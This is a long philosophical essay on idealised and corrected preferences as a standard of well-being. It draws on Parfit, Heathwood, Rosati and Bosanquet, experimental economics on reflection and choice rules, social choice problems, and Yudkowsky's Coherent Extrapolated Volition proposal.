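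Parfit suggested counting only global preferences, which concern a whole life or a large part of it. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, raises a problem for this view with a case in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill you. You decide that their lives matter as much as yours, and you divert it. On the whole you prefer to die to save them, yet this is surely not what is best for you. Totalling your satisfied desires gives the right result here, because you will satisfy very few once you are dead, but it gives the wrong result about the drug.

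Heathwood's solution is to distinguish two senses of wanting. A person may want something only in the sense that they are disposed to try to get it, or they may also find it genuinely appealing. He thinks people benefit only from satisfying the second kind of desire. Warren Quinn described a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off. If nothing about a playing radio appeals to him, it is hard to see how turning one on benefits him. Parfit's addict may be in a similar position.

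The distinction also handles a case that seems to call for idealisation. A smoker spends a month giving up cigarettes. He craves them almost constantly, but at every moment he wants even more not to smoke, because he knows they cause cancer. At the end of the month he dies of an aneurysm unrelated to smoking. Throughout the month he did what he most wanted, but he was miserable and gained nothing from it. Those who idealise can say that he wouldn't have wanted to give up if he had known about the aneurysm. Heathwood gets the same result without the extra information. He sets aside the desire to abstain because abstaining, unlike smoking, didn't appeal to the man, who had merely resolved to do it.

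In another of Heathwood's examples, you are craving the last slice of pizza, but you tell your friend that you are full, and for the rest of the evening you are still glad that your friend had it. Information doesn't seem to help here, because you have made no mistake that it would correct. Even so, you gave something up, which is hard to explain on a theory that counts your strongest preference. The theory of attraction explains it easily if the slice appealed to you and your duty to be generous didn't.

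Enoch thinks that theories like these face his challenge too, because a theorist who counts only some actual desires has to explain why the rest don't count. He put this question to Hubin, who counts only what people want for its own sake, and to Noggle, who counts desires that people identify with more strongly. I think Heathwood has the best answer. Subjectivists start from the idea that what is good for someone must appeal to them, and a bare disposition to turn on radios doesn't make doing so appealing. Hubin's restriction is less natural. Heathwood describes a father who badly wants to see top grades on his son's report card. Even if he wants them only as a means to something else, seeing them still seems to do him good.

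Actual desires are nonetheless hard to use as a standard of value, because what a person will want later often depends on what they choose now. Someone deciding whether to try pineapple, or whether to become a teacher, has to consider those later desires. In *Philosopher Spotlight*, a philosophy blog post about his own work, Lin (2021) describes this problem for theories on which a person's future desires give them reasons to act now. A theorist has to say which possible future desires count. Lin thinks he has a solution that also works for a similar problem about the desires people would have if they were idealised.

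Lin argued in a 2019 article that subjectivists needn't idealise, but he isn't a subjectivist himself. He thinks nearly all existing subjectivist theories have implausible implications about newborn babies. He leans towards the view that several kinds of thing are good for people, at least one of which doesn't depend on their attitudes. Satisfying desires or achieving goals may also be one of these goods. A theorist with such a view can give actual desires some weight without using them to explain every case.

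### Goods that leave a person cold

Enoch also used subjectivism's own starting point against idealisation. Railton wanted an account of a person's good that wouldn't be "intolerably alienating". Roughly, something that doesn't appeal to a person at all doesn't seem to be good for them. Enoch pointed out that this idea is about the person as they actually are. If Maya's good has to appeal to Maya, it seems odd to consult an improved version of her instead.

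Sobel replies that people aren't usually alienated from things merely because they haven't discovered them yet. Parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be strange to refuse the advice because the desires it would produce weren't yet their own. Also, people are often alienated from desires they actually have. Frankfurt's unwilling addict regards his craving as foreign to him. If the aim is to connect the addict with his own good, it would be perverse to give that craving the same authority as everything else he wants.

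Williams held that a person's reasons must be capable of motivating them. If reasons always did motivate people, nobody could fail to act on a reason through laziness or confusion. So his theory has to allow for a difference between what moves a person now and what would move them after sound deliberation.

Sobel is right about restaurants, but in his examples the informed person differs little from the actual one, and the visitor will enjoy the meal as they are. The worry is more serious when the actual person would remain indifferent to the thing even after getting it. Suppose an informed version of a man has learned to love twelve-hour operas and wants the actual man to attend them. The actual man goes every week for a year and is bored throughout. Telling him that he would enjoy them if he were different doesn't help. Correcting his preferences was supposed to identify what suits him,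 but if the correction changes him enough, the result suits someone else. Carlsmith's galaxy Joe and his patterns of light are an extreme case of this problem.

Connie Rosati proposed a limit in *Internalism and the Good for a Person* (1996). Like Railton's view, her two-tier internalism looks to what a person would want under suitable conditions, but it adds that the conditions must have authority for the actual person, at least when that person is sober and aware. What Maya would want after a month in a classroom therefore bears on her good if she would care about it in an ordinary clear-headed moment, but what she would want with a vastly more powerful brain does not if she would be indifferent to it.

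This seems to put the authority in the right place, and it helps with some earlier cases. Gibbard's civil servant, when thinking clearly, may well deny that an hour picturing what bribes could buy him would teach him anything about how to live. The altruist can say the same about the novel that turns its readers into egoists. Both could admit that they would form the corrupted preferences, but they need not treat them as discoveries.

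Similarly, Williams argued that any rational deliberator has a general interest in being correctly informed. If so, people already authorise the correction of their preferences by facts. But people sometimes prefer not to know. A clear-headed woman may refuse a genetic test because she would rather plan her life without the result. On Rosati's view, her refusal may limit which informed preferences have authority for her. That seems acceptable when she has decided about this test in particular, but less so when someone avoids every unwelcome fact.

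Rosati's requirement also depends on how well the actual person judges conditions. A man in a cult may be sober, awake and calm, and sincerely believe that the best way to see what matters is to spend a month alone with the leader's recorded talks. If we asked what he would think about conditions after learning how the talks affect people, we would be correcting his view of how to correct himself, and he could ask what gives that correction its authority. Sobel says he would resist Rosati's proposal, but he thinks it connects people with their good better than deferring to every actual desire would. The cult example suggests that the proposal achieves this connection partly by leaving some mistakes uncorrected.

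### What Bosanquet could say

Sobel's list of philosophers who developed or endorsed full-information accounts runs from Sidgwick to Shelly Kagan and doesn't include Bosanquet, so we have to reconstruct his position in this dispute. He appears to think that reflection tracks value. He holds that an object's power to satisfy a mind depends on how comprehensive and consistent the object is, even before anyone reflects on it. The party fits badly with the man's exam and his friendships even if he isn't thinking about them at eleven o'clock, but thinking about them puts him in a better position to notice. Bosanquet can therefore trust reflection because it helps people detect something that doesn't depend on it, and Enoch's challenge doesn't apply to him.

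Bosanquet can also justify a correction that Sobel's answer leaves out. Sobel gives people a reason to see each option as it is, but not to consider their interests side by side. Bosanquet can supply that reason, because an object's fit with the rest of a life is part of what people are trying to detect.

In return, Bosanquet has to defend his account of what reflection detects. McTaggart's gasometer already made it doubtful that value rises and falls with unity. Bosanquet also needs some reason to think that reflection is good at detecting both comprehensiveness and consistency, since it may be better at one than the other. A man reviewing his commitments can make them consistent by persuading himself to give up half of them. His interests then no longer conflict, but they are narrower, and he may still feel that he finally sees his life clearly.

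The alienation worry at first affects Bosanquet's view less, because he holds that something is valuable for Maya only if it could satisfy her. But he admits that enough correction would leave her unable to recognise her own will, so she has the same complaint as the man at the opera.

A more cautious follower of Bosanquet could say that reflection tracks what would actually satisfy a person, and that coherence is a rough guide to this. We could partly test this view by checking whether people are disappointed when they get what they chose on reflection. The corrected preference would then be only evidence of a person's good, so someone could prefer something with full information and still be wrong about what is good for him.

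Suppose a man would rather learn that his business partner has been cheating him than remain happily ignorant, although he knows the truth will make him miserable for years. If what is good for him is whatever he prefers with full information, learning the truth is good for him. If reflection only tracks satisfaction, ignorance seems better for him. Bosanquet wouldn't want to say this, and could answer that the ignorant man's satisfaction is incomplete because it depends on a partnership that isn't what he thinks it is. But the ignorant man would never feel that anything was missing, so nobody could check this answer by waiting to see whether he was disappointed.

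## What happens to preferences when people reflect

Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) ran a small test of whether people are later disappointed with what they choose on reflection. They asked some students to think about the reasons for their likes and dislikes, then let all the students choose a poster to take home. Those who had thought about their reasons tended to choose a different kind of poster from the rest, and about three weeks later they were less satisfied with it.

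The researchers' explanation is that people who look for reasons concentrate on whatever is easy to put into words. A student can say what is funny about a captioned picture of a cat, but she may not know why she likes a Monet. So she persuades herself that she prefers the cat picture, and by the end of the month she no longer finds it funny and wishes she had the Monet.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. According to JoVE's teaching summary of the experiment, *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the students who gave no reasons had preferences very similar to the experts'. In a second study, 243 students stated their preferences among college courses. Some analysed their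 reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course, and both groups' preferences moved away from expert opinion.

The jam experiment is weaker evidence than the poster experiment, because a student who likes runny jam isn't making a mistake just because experts prefer it firm. The poster experiment compares people's choices with their own later feelings, which is closer to what a theory of well-being needs. Even so, Wilson and colleagues admit that changing an attitude by thinking about it need not be harmful, since the new attitude might be better informed. They assume that people often form satisfactory preferences without being prompted to reflect, which is plausible for pictures and jam but less so for pensions.

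Sidgwick and Brandt wanted people to imagine the facts vividly, which is different from explaining why they like something. Maya, for example, pictured an evening with the case files, but nobody asked her to justify minding it. The experiments are a bigger problem for Smith, whose fully rational person wants justified desires, because people may give up a good desire when they can't think how to defend it.

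Giving reasons can also help. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews experiments in which people's choice between two options depends on whether the experimenter describes the results as lives saved or lives lost. In one experiment, asking participants to write down their reasons first removed the effect of the wording. In three others, which included a different pair of descriptions, writing down reasons only reduced the effect. So giving reasons may be more useful for correcting the influence of wording than for choosing a picture.

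### Savage corrects himself

Other experimenters give people no new facts about their options and ask only whether their choices fit together. Many of these experiments go back to a problem that the French economist Maurice Allais put to the American statistician Leonard Savage. Imagine that someone will draw one of a hundred numbered tickets, and that you must choose first between A and B, and then between C and D:

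| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A guarantees them a fortune, then choose D over C because D is nearly as likely to pay and its prize is five times as large. But A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D. On the first eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B to D. Savage held that people should ignore the tickets on which their options pay the same, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

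Savage himself had chosen A and D. After laying out the tickets in this way, he reversed one of his preferences and wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error". He granted that in an important sense preferences can't be in error, because they are entirely subjective, but he thought that in a subtler sense they can be.

Savage had built a theory of rational choice on this principle, so he had more reason than most people to keep it. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested it on people with no such stake. One experiment had only 29 participants, and their choices were hypothetical. Few of them changed their minds after reading an explanation of the conflict. In another experiment, which Benjamin and colleagues call puzzling, participants read arguments for and against the principle before choosing. They rated the argument against it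 as more compelling, but in Allais's problem most chose as the principle requires.

An earlier study seemed more favourable to Savage. In 1968, Kenneth MacCrimmon spent about half an hour discussing several such principles with business executives, and most of their choices fitted the principles either from the start or after the discussion. But later researchers worried that an experimenter might unintentionally reveal which answer he prefers in a discussion that long.

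### Rules that people accept and then break

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) took 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, through a three-stage experiment in which nobody argued with the participants.

1. Participants saw six rules and decided, for each one, whether to let it choose for them or to make their own choice. They also saw the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A".
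2. They chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. The experimenters had picked lotteries on which people often break the rules.
3. Whenever a participant had accepted a rule and then broken it, the rule and the choices appeared together on the screen. The participant could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything alone.

One randomly chosen decision determined what each participant won. Participants accepted the sensible rules about 85 per cent of the time and the opposite rules about 10 per cent of the time. But those who had accepted a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30 per cent of the time, while those who hadn't accepted it broke it 24 per cent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

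The sensible rules led to 468 conflicts. The table shows what participants did about them, and about their conflicts with the opposite rules:

| Rule | Changed the choices | Dropped the rule | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an option you didn't choose shouldn't change your choice | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| If you choose A over B and B over C, choose A over C | 66% | 5% | 17% |
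| Mixing both options with the same third lottery shouldn't change your choice | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Choose the lottery with better chances at every level of prize | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All the opposite rules | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, participants changed both or changed their choices without removing the conflict. The rule about mixing is closely related to Savage's principle.

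Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that people often regard their own violations as mistakes. But some of the 47 per cent may have changed their choices just because a rule was on the screen, since participants also did this in a fifth of their conflicts with rules designed to be unattractive. The researchers repeated part of the experiment online with 500 people, using the rule about mixing. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and changed them to fit its opposite at the same rate. The researchers attribute this partly to less attentive participants, but the online results still give little support to the idea that people revised because the rule appealed to them.

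The online participants also took a test of whether they could resist tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit the rule about mixing more often than they dropped the rule (36 per cent versus 17 per cent). Those who scored above average did each about equally often. If Savage's error were obvious to anyone who thought carefully, we would expect the better reasoners to have sided with the rule more often.

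In more than a third of conflicts, people changed neither the rule nor the choice. Some may have been tired. People left 31 per cent of conflicts alone at their first opportunity to revise and 40 per cent at their last, though this difference could be chance. Others may not have understood the conflict. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on the rule about removing an option. They conclude that people see violations as mistakes only for that rule and the rule about A, B and C. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the more demanding rules even when someone points them out.

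### Breaking a rule on purpose

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the Ohio design had flattered the rules. Almost any rule looks sensible beside its opposite, and nothing on the screen suggested why a person might want to break it. They therefore showed 237 participants at the University of Bonn four sensible rules without any opposites, and chose lotteries that gave people a reason to disobey. In one problem, a computer would draw a number from 1 to 100:

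| | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Each lottery gives a 20 per cent chance of €30. The first gives a 42 per cent chance of €9 and the second only 38 per cent, so the rule about better chances favours the first. But if the number 90 comes up, someone who took the first lottery wins nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates that kind of regret may prefer to avoid it even if that means a slightly lower chance of €9, and it is hard to say what they have overlooked.

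At the end, participants could revise everything, including choices that already fitted the rules. Each participant had four rules, which gave 948 cases, and the researchers could clearly classify a violation in about a quarter of them. They called a violation a mistake if the participant finally accepted the rule and changed the choices to fit it, and intentional if the participant finally rejected the rule and still broke it. About 70 per cent of these violations were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes.

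The two experiments differ partly in whom they count. In Bonn, a participant who rejected a rule at the start, broke it and changed nothing counts as an intentional violator. In Ohio, that person would have had no conflict to resolve and so would not appear in the table. Leaving out people who never liked a rule makes violations look more like mistakes. But the Bonn method can't distinguish someone who rejected a rule after thinking hard about it from someone who was bored and wanted to leave. We can't learn from either figure how many people would reject these rules after careful thought.

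### Two visits to the laboratory

People can remove a conflict without finding out what they prefer. The woman with the job offer in Lisbon could remove hers in three different ways. If she chose one today and another next month, we would doubt that she had discovered much.

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them repeated the exercise two to four weeks later. Without stating a rule, the researchers showed students two of their own choices between what were in effect the same investments, laid out differently, and asked whether it made sense to choose differently. Students who came twice revised 46.0 per cent of the inconsistent pairs. When asked the same question about pairs that already matched, students changed only 1.9 per cent, so they weren't revising just because somebody had asked.

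Between the start of the first visit and the end of the second, students' inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 per cent of those possible, and their circular rankings fell from 38.1 to 5.3 per cent. But some students chose differently between a safe and a risky investment depending on whether they had earlier turned down another safe one, and this was about as common at the end (14.2 per cent) as at the beginning (13.9 per cent). They may simply care about what they have given up, like the man who fears regret.

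Students' choices were much less consistent from one visit to the next. Their choices before reconsidering matched across the two visits 68.1 per cent of the time, and their final choices matched 72.2 per cent. Some of the mismatch arose because most students faced different sums of money on their second visit. Among those who faced the same sums, the figures were 72.5 and 77.7 per cent. So reflection made their choices more consistent, but only by about five percentage points, and more than a fifth of their final choices still differed.

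Benjamin and colleagues take their idea of a corrected choice from philosophers including Railton, Smith and Lewis. They recognise that they must also assume that a little more deliberation brings people closer to what they would choose after full deliberation. Maya's case shows how this assumption could fail, because correcting only her first mistake would have left her worse off. The researchers saw no such reversals within a session, which is mildly reassuring.

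But the sessions were short compared with the reflection the philosophers had in mind. The survey took about an hour per visit, and the students, who were about 21, were dividing up imaginary income for life after 65. Nobody in these experiments on risk had to compare a career with a marriage, or live with the result long enough to regret it. The experiments are good evidence that people will remove some conflicts among their choices when they see those choices side by side. They can't show what anyone would want after reflecting fully on a life, or whether such reflection would lead to a single answer.

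### True preferences and economic policy

Economists have used corrected preferences for decades without waiting for that evidence. In the early twentieth century, A. C. Pigou thought that welfare consisted of states of consciousness. He couldn't measure these directly, so he proposed to measure them in money, through people's desires. As Heathwood recounts, later economists came to regard the satisfaction of preferences as welfare itself. This made mistaken preferences a bigger problem, because satisfying them now counted as welfare, whereas Pigou could treat them as a faulty measure of it.

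Harsanyi, who held that a person's own preferences are the ultimate criterion of what is good for them, dealt with this by distinguishing the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences. Roughly, he defined true preferences as those people would have if they "had all the relevant factual information", reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. An economist can then say that a man who buys a useless medicine doesn't truly prefer it to keeping his money.

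The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied a similar idea to policy under the name libertarian paternalism. They wanted governments and employers to arrange choices so that people end up better off by their own judgement but can still choose otherwise. For example, an employer might enrol everyone in a pension scheme and let them opt out. Since nobody has to stay in, this largely avoids Berlin's objection to coercing people in the name of their real selves. But the employer still needs some idea of what employees would prefer if they thought about it properly.

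Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest their method could supply such information. If a saver wants her choices to follow a rule but keeps breaking it, an adviser might make her better off by giving her an investment she wouldn't have picked. This seems reasonable if she has seen the conflict and sided with the rule, but it would be much riskier to assume that she would side with it. In the Ohio laboratory, participants changed their choices to fit the rule about mixing in only 34 per cent of conflicts, so an adviser who imposed it on everyone would often have gone against what they finally said they wanted.

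### The inner rational agent

In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenged the assumption behind such policies. They called the usual method preference purification, because it tries to recover people's real preferences by removing the effects of mistakes. They argued that this method treats a person as a perfectly rational agent with complete and consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences before they become choices. In their view, psychology gives us no general reason to believe that such an agent exists.

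One of Thaler and Sunstein's favourite examples is a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever they see first. Suppose a man takes cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is. He knows how both taste and how both will affect his weight. Even with unlimited powers of reasoning, he may still prefer whichever is in front. He has made no logical error, and learning more facts would not change his choice. A planner who says the man really prefers fruit has to assume that he has an underlying preference that doesn't depend on the display.

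Hausman replied that economists needn't suppose this. According to Benjamin and colleagues, he thinks it can be useful to attribute a stable underlying preference to someone without claiming that it exists as a separate thing in their head. On this view, a purified preference is "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to that person. If the man tells the planner that he is trying to lose weight and would like the fruit in front, the planner has good evidence about what he wants.

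This is a good reply when the man has a view, but Sugden and his colleagues can ask what happens when he has none. Fumagalli (2025) sets out their challenge as a dilemma in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. If informed preferences are attitudes people actually have, we lack evidence that they are complete and consistent. If they are merely attitudes people would have in other circumstances, it is unclear how they bear on the welfare of people as they are.

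The Cornell experiment is some help with the first half of the dilemma. More than a fifth of the students' final choices differed between the two visits. If the students had arrived with complete preferences and reflection had removed their errors, these choices should have matched closely, apart from any real change of mind in between. When students explained why they had revised a choice, 46 per cent of their answers were that they had made a mistake, and 38 per cent were that answering so many questions had changed what they wanted. The first answer fits the picture of an inner agent quite well, but the second suggests that the experiment helped to create some of the preferences it was meant to uncover.

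Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that the variance of random error in students' choices fell by roughly 70 per cent. But their calculation assumes that each student has a definite attitude to risk at every stage, and counts every departure from it as error. The estimate therefore can't show that Sugden and his colleagues are wrong to doubt that people have such attitudes.

Fumagalli thinks economists can avoid the dilemma by adopting a less demanding standard. He defends preferences that are accurately informed and reasonably consistent, which people can form in real life, rather than the ideal preferences of a person with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. Such preferences matter, he argues, because people who satisfy them tend to be better at achieving their own aims. Someone with circular preferences, for instance, might pay a little to swap C for B, a little more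 to swap B for A, and more again to swap A for C, and end up with C again and less money.

He also draws on a method from the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel, who count one option as better for a person than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. This resembles ranking Maya's careers by what every admissible correction agrees on, but it uses the choices people actually make. If the man in the cafeteria never takes the rice pudding when he could have cake or fruit, both are better for him. Since he sometimes takes cake over fruit and sometimes the reverse, neither of those is better for him than the other, unless some of his choices rest on a demonstrable mistake about what is on offer.

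This avoids inventing a preference for him, but the planner still has to put something at the front of the counter. She can ask him, as Hausman's reply suggests. If he shrugs, she may put the fruit first because it is healthier, or the cake first because it sells better, but either way she can't claim to be carrying out his own considered judgement.

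## Whose idealised preferences to serve, and how to combine them

Most people who decide for others decide for many at once. A cafeteria planner, for example, may find that one customer's considered preference for fruit conflicts with another's for cake. Bosanquet, in *The Philosophical Theory of the State*, made harmony with other people's wants part of correcting each person's own, so on his view a fully corrected will is already a shared one.

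### The general will

Bosanquet took from Rousseau a contrast between the general will, which aims at a common interest, and the will of all, which is only a sum of private wills. Counting votes can't distinguish them, because even a unanimous vote expresses only the will of all if each voter was thinking about his own gain.

Bosanquet's example comes from ancient Athens, where the state owned profitable silver mines. Themistocles persuaded the citizens to spend the revenue on a fleet instead of sharing it out, and the fleet later defeated the Persians at Salamis. Bosanquet imagines that the assembly had voted to share out the money. Every citizen might have been content, but he thinks they would not have got what they really willed.

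The example doesn't show as much as Bosanquet needs. If the Persians would otherwise have sacked the city, most citizens had a private reason to want ships, and with Sidgwick's perfect forecast they would have voted for the fleet without any appeal to a common will. An oarsman who was going to drown at Salamis is a better test. The fleet was good for Athens, but it is much less clear that it was good for him. Bosanquet says that a person's true interest often demands effort and perhaps self-sacrifice, and that anyone who pursued it would be pursuing the common interest. But he seems to get this result by defining a true interest as one that people share.

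Rousseau hoped to find the general will by having citizens vote in small assemblies, without parties, so that their private interests would cancel out. Bosanquet, who trusted laws and customs more than any vote, thought this method would produce the "will of all", which Rousseau had warned against, because it treats a nation as a crowd of separate individuals.

### Similar wills are not one will

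In *The Metaphysical Theory of the State*, Hobhouse grants that if your will and mine became completely rational, we would accept the same principles, but he denies that we would then share one will. He sets out the argument he is attacking roughly as follows.

1. I have a real will, which is what I ought to be and often am not.
2. You have one too, and so does everyone else.
3. These real wills are alike in character, so they are the same.
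4. Since they are the same, together they make up one self.

The last step is mistaken. Two copies of a newspaper are the same in content, but if someone burns one, the other survives. Hobhouse says that memories, expectations, feelings and bodily sensations hold a self together and belong to only one person. When his child has toothache, he feels pity or anxiety, not toothache. Even if he did feel a similar pain, it would be separate from the child's.

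He traces the mistake to the word "experience". Two people can share an experience in the sense that both smell the same rose, but neither has the other's smelling of it.

Whether he is right makes a large practical difference. If everyone's corrected will were literally one will, nobody could lose when a government acted on it. If the wills are only alike, people may accept the same principle and still come into conflict. For example, two mothers may agree that a mother should put her own child first, but still conflict if both children need the only available hospital bed.

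*The Metaphysical Theory of the State* describes law as the work of countless wills, which sometimes act together and sometimes conflict. So a citizen can reasonably ask for a say in the law, but not for a law that always matches his own will.

### Three considered rankings and no winner

Ruth, Simon and Tess have inherited their mother's house. They could sell it, let it to tenants or keep it for family holidays. In this invented example, each of them knows all the relevant facts, has imagined each outcome vividly and has made their own wants consistent. Their idealised rankings are:

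| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Sell | Let | Keep |
| Simon | Let | Keep | Sell |
| Tess | Keep | Sell | Let |

Write x for selling, y for letting and z for keeping. Ruth and Tess prefer x to y, Ruth and Simon prefer y to z, and Simon and Tess prefer z to x. The majority's preferences are therefore

x ≻ y, y ≻ z, z ≻ x.

Each sibling's preferences are consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The French philosopher Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. It remains even though the siblings have already corrected their preferences.

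They could vote on two options first and then put the winner against the third. But the option left out of the first vote wins, so whoever chooses the order can choose the result. If they start with selling and letting, for example, keeping wins.

One might try to break the circle by asking how strongly each of them feels. Suppose they score the options out of ten:

| | Sell | Let | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
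| Ruth | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Simon | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Tess | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 19 |

Keeping the house now has the highest total. But Ruth may say that she cares twice as much as the others, because she is in debt and they aren't. If we double her scores, selling gets 25, letting 22 and keeping 19. Adding up strengths of preference, as Harsanyi's utilitarianism does, works only if we can compare one person's points with another's, and we can't do that from the siblings' rankings.

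Other methods besides majority voting have this sort of difficulty. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* connects impossibility results in ethics with AI design. Engineers often give an AI system a utility function, which scores every outcome on one scale. Eckersley argues that this causes trouble when there are several independent objectives that can't be reduced to one another.

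Bosanquet could object that the siblings have corrected their wants separately. Tess might not have taken Ruth's debts to heart, and if she did, she might put selling first. Then two of the three would want to sell, and the circle would disappear. This is an advantage of reflecting together, but the result may depend on who gives way more easily. If Tess is soft-hearted and Ruth is stubborn, harmonising their wants will tend to produce what Ruth wanted at the start.

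### Four decisions that come first

Before anyone can serve a group's idealised preferences, they have to make at least four decisions.

1. Who counts? The siblings could consider only themselves, or also Ruth's baby, the future tenants and their dead mother, who wanted the house to stay in the family.
2. Does each person reflect alone or with the others?
3. What happens where the results differ? The siblings could vote, compare strengths, draw lots or leave the house alone.
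4. Can someone who objects now stop the plan, even if an idealised version of that person would approve of it?

A group has no idealised preferences until someone has decided whose preferences to count and how to combine them, so it can't make those decisions simply by consulting its idealised preferences. It can, however, start with provisional answers and let people revise them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

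In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considered what people should ask of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, if they could make it pursue whatever they chose. He thought that a fixed list of moral principles would permanently preserve its authors' mistakes. He proposed instead that the machine should predict what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on those wishes where they agree. He called what a person would want under those conditions their volition.

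Yudkowsky's first condition is that people know more. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky is closer to Sidgwick and Railton than to Bosanquet on this condition.

The second condition is that people think faster, which Yudkowsky extends to thinking better. Someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks, when another week's thought would show them a simpler way. In Bosanquet's account, generations of people do most of this extra thinking by trial and error. This is slow, but people have lived with the results, whereas a machine would only predict where further thought would lead.

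Yudkowsky also idealises people by making them more like the people they wish they were. In his example, Fred plans to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. His real motive is hatred, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated less. Yudkowsky therefore doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. Frankfurt would see Fred as someone at odds with one of his own desires. Bosanquet similarly says that we recognise our real self as "imperative upon us", although we obey it badly. But he would probably look for a legitimate need behind the hatred, as he did with sexual passion, and try to find a place for that need, whereas Yudkowsky is content for Fred to get rid of the hatred.

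Yudkowsky's condition that we "had grown up farther together" is the closest to Bosanquet's clause about other people. People influence one another, and Yudkowsky wants to predict what Fred would decide under the influences that make people kinder, not what he would decide alone in a padded cell. Both writers reject purely solitary reflection, but Bosanquet requires my wants to fit with other people's before he counts them as fully corrected, while Yudkowsky requires only that other people have had a chance to influence what I want. On Yudkowsky's account, Fred and Steve could grow up together for a very long time and still have conflicting volitions.

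His next two conditions deal with such conflicts. The machine should act where predictions of what people would want converge. Where the predictions depend on chance or on decisions that people haven't yet made, it should leave the options open. Maya's two orders of work experience would be an example. Bosanquet offers no comparable instruction, because he expects correction to lead to one result.

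The machine should also act where people's wishes reinforce one another instead of cancelling out. Yudkowsky says that a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent, so this isn't a majority vote. Bosanquet also refused to identify the general will by counting votes, but he looked at whether the votes concerned a common interest, not at how strongly people felt. Yudkowsky's rule requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings, and he doesn't supply a scale, so Ruth could still insist that her points count double.

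The last two conditions apply the procedure to itself. The machine should count only those desires that people would want it to count, and it should be able to rewrite or replace the whole procedure if that is what people would want. Bosanquet has no separate step for the first condition. The second is a little like his view that lawmakers are organs through which a society criticises and reinterprets itself. But citizens can usually see what a law does before they decide to change it, whereas Yudkowsky wants the machine to act on complaints before anyone makes them ("if we predictably scream later, the rules change now").

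To find out which desires Fred would want to count, the machine has to consult some version of Fred. Yudkowsky says it has to start with the actual Fred and proceed in rounds, so that a slightly better-informed Fred helps to decide the next improvement. He acknowledges that different starting procedures might lead to different, equally stable results, which is much the same worry as Carlsmith's about his many idealised selves. He says he could accept that if each result were a good place to live. But then he is judging how good the results are, which the procedure was supposed to determine.

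The likeness between the two accounts doesn't show that Bosanquet influenced Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, from a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed, lists the theory's closest academic antecedents as the reflective equilibrium of Rawls and Nelson Goodman, the ideal advisor theories of Harsanyi and Railton, and the moral functionalism of Frank Jackson. The list doesn't include Bosanquet. There are only so many ways to correct people's wishes without imposing values from outside, so it isn't surprising if two writers who want to do this reach similar accounts.

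### How far to follow a corrected will

Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how strange your corrected volition would look to you. It is at a short distance if you would readily agree with it once someone explained it, at a medium distance if you would need long education and argument first, and at a long distance if you would find it incomprehensible.

Yudkowsky thinks people helping a friend should normally keep to short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should trust a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. These limits largely meet Berlin's worry. But Yudkowsky allows the machine to go further, because it would predict people better than we do and wouldn't have our tendency to meddle in other people's lives for their own good. Until someone builds such a machine, if anyone can, Berlin's worry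 applies to whoever claims to have built one.

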